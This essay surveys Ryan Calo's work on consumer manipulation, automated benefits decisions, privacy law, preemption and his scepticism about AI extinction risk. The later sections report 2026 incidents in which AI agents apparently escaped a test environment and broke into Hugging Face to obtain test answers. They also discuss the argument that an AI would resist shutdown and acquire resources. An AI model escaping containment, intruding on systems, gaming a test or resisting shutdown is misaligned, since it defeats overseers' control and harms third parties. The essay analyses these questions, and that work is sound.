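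Calo opens with the example of a man trying not to snack who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when his willpower is lowest. He based it on research suggesting that willpower runs down over the day. Large attempts to replicate that research have since found little or no effect. This undermines the example more than the argument, because a firm can observe when a customer gives in and act on that without knowing the cause.

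Calo answers three objections: that none of this is new, that it harms nobody, and that the First Amendment protects it as speech. He grants that sellers have always got a feel for their customers, but he considers it new to combine that personal attention with data on a mass scale. The free-speech objection is a serious obstacle to legislation. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors.

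Uber became Calo's main case. *The Taking Economy* (2017), which he wrote with Alex Rosenblat, an ethnographer who has studied ride-hailing, criticised "sharing economy" firms for their advantages in information and power. Uber sits between passengers and drivers, so it can monitor and steer both, and the drivers may depend on it for their living. Calo's favourite detail is that Uber once looked at whether people were more willing to pay surge prices when their phone batteries were nearly dead. Keith Chen, then the company's head of economic research, told NPR in 2016 that they were, but that Uber did not use this to set fares. The example shows that a firm can detect when customers are vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that Uber charged them more for it.

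Later evidence is also mixed. The Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of tricking people into joining its Prime service, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle. The penalty for manipulative design was large, but the design was much the same for everybody, as in Hanson and Kysar's original theory. Mozilla and Consumers International came closer to Calo's version when they found Tinder charging American users from $4.99 to $26.99 for the same service, with older people tending to pay more. But pricing by age is far less precise than finding the moment when a particular person will give in.

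One remedy Calo has suggested is a consumer subject review board, which would vet a company's studies of its own customers much as a university's ethics board vets research on people. Another is to make companies offer a paid version of their service with more privacy. He has also defended the much-mocked privacy notice, arguing that firms could show people what happens to their data instead of burying the explanation in a document.

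### Agencies that cannot explain their own decisions

Governments use the same kinds of software on people who cannot switch to another provider. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, replaced nurses with an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people on Medicaid would get. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were left worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet. When recipients sued, officials admitted in court that they had missed the errors the plaintiffs found and often lacked the expertise to find them. A court stopped Arkansas from using the system, but New York kept using the same algorithm.

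Lawyers usually treat such a case as a failure of due process, meaning the right to reasons and a fair hearing, and ask how to restore it. Calo and Danielle Citron, a law professor who had done much of the early work on that question, argue that automation can also undermine the case for an agency's own authority. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. On the standard account, Congress may hand some of it to agencies because the world is too complicated for legislators, and agencies have the expertise and flexibility to keep up. Courts defer to agencies for similar reasons. But an agency that relies on software it doesn't understand has given up its expertise, and its flexibility too if the software leaves officials no room for judgement.

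Calo and Citron acknowledge that their argument could help people who want to abolish the agencies, which they say they do not want. They blame much of the automation on politicians who underfund agencies, and recommend that agencies adopt only technology that adds to their expertise or responsiveness.

The strongest reply is that software might make an agency more expert. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects responsible automation to advance the values of administrative law, and thinks algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do. He worries that an automated state would lack empathy. The Arkansas case does not refute him, because that system was not responsible automation. The disagreement is over how often a short-staffed agency that buys software from a contractor will automate responsibly. The record Calo and Citron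 assemble, which includes a similar tool in Idaho, supports their side, though they drew much of it from lawsuits, which people seldom bring over software that works.

One of their premises, that courts defer to expert agencies, has weakened since. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Agencies still need expertise to persuade judges, so losing it may now hurt them more.

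Calo is more hopeful about computers that help officials plan. *Modeling Through* (2022) starts from the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that policymakers mostly "muddle through" because they cannot foresee what a measure will do. A computer model might let them test a policy before it takes effect. Officials would still make the decision, unlike in Arkansas, but they would need to understand the model well enough to overrule it. Calo warns that they may trust the model too much, that it may fail in conditions its builders did not expect, that it will leave out whatever nobody can measure, and that its numbers can hide value judgements.

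### What he asked Congress for

In July 2024 Calo presented the consumer half of this work to the Senate Commerce Committee. Privacy statutes commonly protect sensitive data, such as medical records, but not ordinary data. Calo (2024), in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, argued that AI breaks down this distinction because it can "derive the intimate from the available". A system trained on many people's records learns which ordinary facts tend to go with a sensitive one, then checks for those facts in a new person's data. The retailer Target used this method to identify pregnant customers from changes in their shopping habits.

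He overstated another example when he said that companies can diagnose postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 per cent accuracy. The study he cited predicted which new mothers would show marked changes in mood and behaviour online, rather than diagnosing depression, and it reached that figure only with posts from the first weeks after the birth.

Calo asked for a comprehensive federal privacy law with three main parts. Companies would have to limit the data they collect and keep. They would have the same obligations for sensitive information they inferred about a person as for information they collected. And the law would forbid certain misuses of data, even if the customer had agreed to them. To explain this last part, he told Senator John Hickenlooper that shoppers can choose how much fat they want in their milk, but nobody asks them to choose how much arsenic. He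 also repeated his request for a new Office of Technology Assessment.

In the transcript of the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), Ted Cruz, the senior Republican, supported a national privacy standard but opposed the proposed American Privacy Rights Act. He said it gave the Federal Trade Commission too much power and brought in "speech police" under the guise of civil rights. He also argued that heavy regulation favours giant companies, and pointed out that the American economy, once about the size of the European Union's, had become nearly 50 per cent larger. That gap has many causes, and Cruz offered no evidence that privacy law was an important one.

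Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers, made a more precise objection to a blanket ban on sensitive inferences: health officials need them to learn, for example, which people lack good food or internet access. This objection largely doesn't apply to Calo's proposal, since he wanted to regulate such inferences, not ban them. Before the hearing, Calo's sister, who sits on the board of a breast cancer charity, had reminded him how useful AI is for finding patterns in medical records.

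The American Privacy Rights Act never reached a floor vote and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. A narrower bill, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar's Take It Down Act, became law that May. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. In written answers after the hearing, Calo had supported the bill but suggested a "reasonable time-frame" for removal instead of its 48-hour deadline, which Congress kept.

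### One rule or fifty

The next dispute was over whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Calo told UW News in March 2026 that if he wanted to sabotage American innovation, he would cut basic research, drive away foreign talent and remove "non-existent hurdles" to AI. He puts preempting state AI laws in the last category because he sees almost no AI regulation to remove. A few states, such as Colorado and Texas, have laws about managing risk, and others deal with particular problems such as deepfakes. He called it "senseless" to eliminate these laws in the name of competing with China, which has its own AI laws. He said that states are supposed to try different rules so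 the country can learn from them, and that a president has no power to tell state legislatures what to do.

He had sounded quite different in 2024, when he told the Senate that expecting companies to follow a patchwork of state privacy laws was "unrealistic and wasteful". Senator Roger Wicker asked whether states should be free to add stronger protection. Calo said that in a perfect world federal law would set a minimum and states could go further, but that large global systems are very hard to run differently in each state. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the hearing, took him to be endorsing preemption.

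The two positions are partly compatible. The federal law Congress was considering in 2024 would have protected people in every state, whereas a bare moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them. But his practical point about global systems applies to AI at least as well as to privacy, and it leads to the best argument for a single rule. If a developer cannot sensibly build a separate model for each state, it will build one that satisfies the strictest large state, and people elsewhere will live under a law they had no vote on. Reed added that the cost falls hardest on small firms. By his count, 19 or 20 states already had comprehensive privacy laws, and he imagined a Nevada bicycle shop trying to tell which of them covered a customer from Utah.

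The idea of states as laboratories comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who said that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Some AI laws meet that condition. If Arkansas restricts the software its own agencies use to ration home care, nobody in Texas is affected. A state that told developers how to train their models would be regulating the whole country, so the case for leaving such rules to Congress is much stronger, provided that Congress passes them.

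## Calo's case against building AI policy around human extinction

Calo has argued for ten years that fear of what AI might become draws attention away from what it is already doing to people. In a comment in Nature, he and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, said that such fears were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms (Crawford and Calo, 2016). One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It instructed doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The program had learned from hospital records that rarely listed these patients as needing further treatment, because the hospital had always moved them straight to intensive care.

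Crawford and Calo complained that there were no agreed methods for measuring how such systems affect people over time, while thought experiments about robot takeovers dominated public debate. They wanted funders to pay for "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on everyone involved, from conception to regulation. That year Calo's lab also co-hosted the first of four White House workshops on AI, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He also sat on Stanford's AI100 panel, which wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The panel saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

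### Three routes to catastrophe

The last part of Calo's 2017 essay on AI policy addresses readers who think his survey of present harms missed the main one. Calo did not believe AI would end the human world, "at least not in anything like the foreseeable future", but he admitted that if it were about to, fixing that world would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He considered three ways AI might end it.

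Calo found next to no support in computer science for the idea that an AI might wake up and kill everyone on purpose. He cited a mainstream view that researchers were hundreds of years from knowing how to build a machine that could intend harm. He argued that even a superintelligence would have no reason to want to rule the world unless somebody programmed it to, and he liked a remark by Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, that computers do not have testosterone.

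An AI might also kill everyone by accident while pursuing a badly chosen goal. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make paperclips destroys the Earth to get the materials. Calo replied that such a machine would have to be both primitive enough to fix on one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He thought that combination was about as unlikely as deliberate malice.

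He was more worried about a person or group using AI to attack society. He could imagine someone compromising nuclear security, destabilising markets or inciting violence with targeted misinformation. But he thought such attacks were unlikely to lead to extinction.

Calo also noted that the warnings came almost entirely from people outside the field, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom. In a draft quoted by the Irish Times (2017), he wrote that the lack of any path to human-level AI "explains" this, but in the published version he wrote only that "some say" it does. In a footnote, he named the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as one of a handful of experts who shared the worry.

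Calo conceded that if there was even a remote chance of AI killing everyone, "perhaps we should pay some attention to the issue". He wrote that how much attention to give it is a difficult policy question. He considered opportunity cost the strongest argument against giving it too much, since attention or money devoted to one problem can't go to another.

### The extinction statement and the break-ins

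In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Calo responded in the online magazine Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere, but he saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI that could form hostile intent or evade every effort to contain it.

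He then asked why the people building AI were the ones raising the alarm, and suggested two motives. Talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with bias, surveillance and lost jobs. Saying that a technology could end the world also implies that it is very powerful, which helps to sell it. "Doomsaying is great marketing", he wrote. He predicted that action to prevent extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

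In person, Calo sounded less certain that the danger was remote. At a public panel that June, he said of extinction that "it could happen if we're not careful with this" (Bray, *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced*). He objected that AI was already causing harm and nobody was doing much about it.

In September 2026 UW News asked Calo how alarming he found that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. Calo said the timing made him "a little skeptical", and he wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as scary as Anthropic's and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. In the same answer he called the agents' emergent behaviour concerning, without retracting anything he had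 written about extinction.

### Whether the danger is still remote

Calo's 2017 statements about AI's capabilities have not held up well. He wrote that no line of AI research led towards a machine that could rival people across all domains. Companies have since built general models that write, program, plan and carry out tasks with thousands of steps. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described great leaps within a year in autonomy, hacking and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Calo's claim that there was no path is now out of date, and "hundreds of years" is no longer a sensible margin of safety. He also wrote that nothing pointed towards fully modelling even a lower mammal's intelligence. That may still be true, but a machine can be dangerous without matching all of a mammal's abilities.

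About half of Calo's 2023 claim still holds. Models that predict the next word turned out to be a good starting point for agents, and one such agent escaped an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate. But getting past one company's precautions is far from defeating every effort to contain it, and nobody has shown that the agent had hostile intent.

The lack of hostile intent is less reassuring than Calo suggested. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Whatever a system's final goal, it is more likely to reach that goal if it keeps running, acquires resources and stops people from changing its instructions. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even without hostile intent. OpenAI's agent also showed, on a small scale, the combination Calo thought unlikely, since it was skilled enough to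 break into another company and single-minded enough to do so for the answers to a test.

Calo had himself described the mechanism behind Bostrom's paperclip machine, in his example of an imaginary hybrid car that gasses a household in pursuit of fuel efficiency. So he and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether any system could be powerful enough to pursue a bad goal against the resistance of everybody on Earth. The break-in is weak evidence on that question, because the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Hugging Face.

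Some of Calo's colleagues gave a better reply than he did. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told UW News that the hacks were somewhat alarming because companies are running complex, connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing. Noah Smith, who works in the same school, said the public had heard that the beast got out of its cage but knew too little about the cage. He pointed to Anthropic's own analysis, which found that the behaviour depended heavily on the model's tools and access and on the experiment's setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the test appeared to be poorly contained and monitored.

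If they are right, the remedies are audits, security standards and liability, which a legislature can require without taking a view on superintelligence. This is a strong reply as far as the 2026 incidents go, but poor safeguards matter more as models improve. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that the models are now capable enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if AI disasters trace back to human failings, somebody has to study the disasters to find out which failings could be fatal.

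Calo's 2017 examples of human attackers also left out biological and chemical weapons, which are now a central worry. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed that an AI system designed to discover medicines could easily be repurposed to propose potential chemical weapons. Even if the path from such weapons to extinction is as narrow as Calo said, an attack that killed a million people would be neither an extinction nor one of the present harms on his list, so a policy debate limited to those two categories has no obvious place for it.

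### What AI researchers think

Calo can no longer say that warnings of human extinction come from outsiders. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 110 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to keep AI under control, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said that 10 per cent seemed a reasonable estimate, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, who was rejoining OpenAI in a safety role, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of it in the very near term.

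These people are eminent but few, and a broad survey of AI researchers found different priorities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers and were asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. About another 4 per cent of replies concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, which many people would count as a related worry.

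The survey supports Calo on priorities, though less than the headline figure suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2024, two years before the break-ins, and only 7.6 per cent of the people they invited responded. Respondents also gave their greatest worry, which does not show how likely they think extinction is. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an older survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A researcher could believe that and still worry most about misinformation. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, was inevitable. This is hard to reconcile with Calo's 2017 description of the field, although respondents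 were not asked when they expected it to arrive.

The philosopher Huw Price offers one way to judge how seriously lawmakers should take a minority's worries about extinction. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He uses commercial flying as a rough guide. Passengers accept about one serious accident in ten million flights, and the standard should be stricter for an accident that would kill everyone alive. On this view, someone who wants to dismiss the danger carries a much heavier burden of proof than someone who wants to investigate it. Price was responding to an editorial in Nature, but his argument also applies to Calo's Undark essay, because calling a risk "low" is not much reason to dismiss it when everyone could die.

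Price does not refute the argument from opportunity cost. Even if the bar for taking a risk seriously is low, a senator still has to decide how many hours to spend on it, and Calo had already granted that this one deserved some. The answer depends partly on the probability. At one in a million, present harms might reasonably take nearly all the hours, but at Hubinger's one in ten they could not. It also depends on whether the hours would do any good. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. That is a fair criticism of the slogans, because a legislator cannot write a rule against a danger nobody has described, but it is less fair to the more careful accounts, which do describe what might go wrong.

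### Whether the warnings distract anyone

Calo worried about researchers being distracted in 2016, policymakers and research funders in 2017, and mainly the public in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim about the public in three experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people in all, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter, though the exact measures varied between experiments.

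The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for present harm. The second experiment offers Calo some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People were more inclined to expect present harms than extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

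This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But it measures what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not how legislators spend their time. Voters can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. Calo wrote in Undark that attending to both problems is possible in theory, but that money and attention are finite in practice. He observed that the signatories had asked for extinction to be a "priority", which means putting it ahead of something else.

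Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check their examples. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Extinction was not among Ted Cruz's objections to the 2024 federal privacy bill. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs between work on current harms and work on existential risk.

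That evidence predates September 2026, when extinction became a subject in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing on the danger. The time spent on these efforts could have gone to other issues, but nobody has shown that it would have gone to privacy or benefits software.

There is also a practical case for Calo's emphasis on present harm, separate from the argument about distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want more public engagement with AI governance, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they argue that messages about extinction had failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon's post has since reached far more people than most campaigns do, though it is too early to know whether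 the alarm will last.

### Who gains from the warning

Calo's suspicion of the industry is reasonable, but a motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits from talking about fires, and fires are still a real danger. Lawmakers have to look at AI systems to learn whether they are dangerous, and the industry's motive is a reason to get that evidence from somebody other than the seller. Price adds that people who stand to lose from a warning also have a motive to discredit whoever gives it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers overruled the engineers who had told them not to launch.

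The marketing explanation also fits some people better than others. The September warnings came weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, and both Benthall and the critics Axios describes found the timing suspicious. But Coxon was leaving the company, and Hinton has said he left Google so he could criticise the industry freely. Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, a statement unlikely to attract investors. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products.

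Calo's prediction about white papers and workshops is a better test of companies' sincerity because it concerns what they would accept. In 2023 he could point to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement but also warned that the company might leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome. In July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Both said they had paused some development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. This goes well beyond white papers, but a sceptic can answer that companies risk little by asking for a slowdown that governments are unlikely to arrange, and the White House's review of new models was still voluntary that September.

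Politicians have asked for more. After the September warnings, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft. He also wanted certification of models before release, criminal penalties for skipping it, mandatory insurance and liability for agents on the open network, and legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Calo has asked for whistleblower protection too, and Khanna's agency would be a much stronger version of the robotics commission Calo proposed in 2014.
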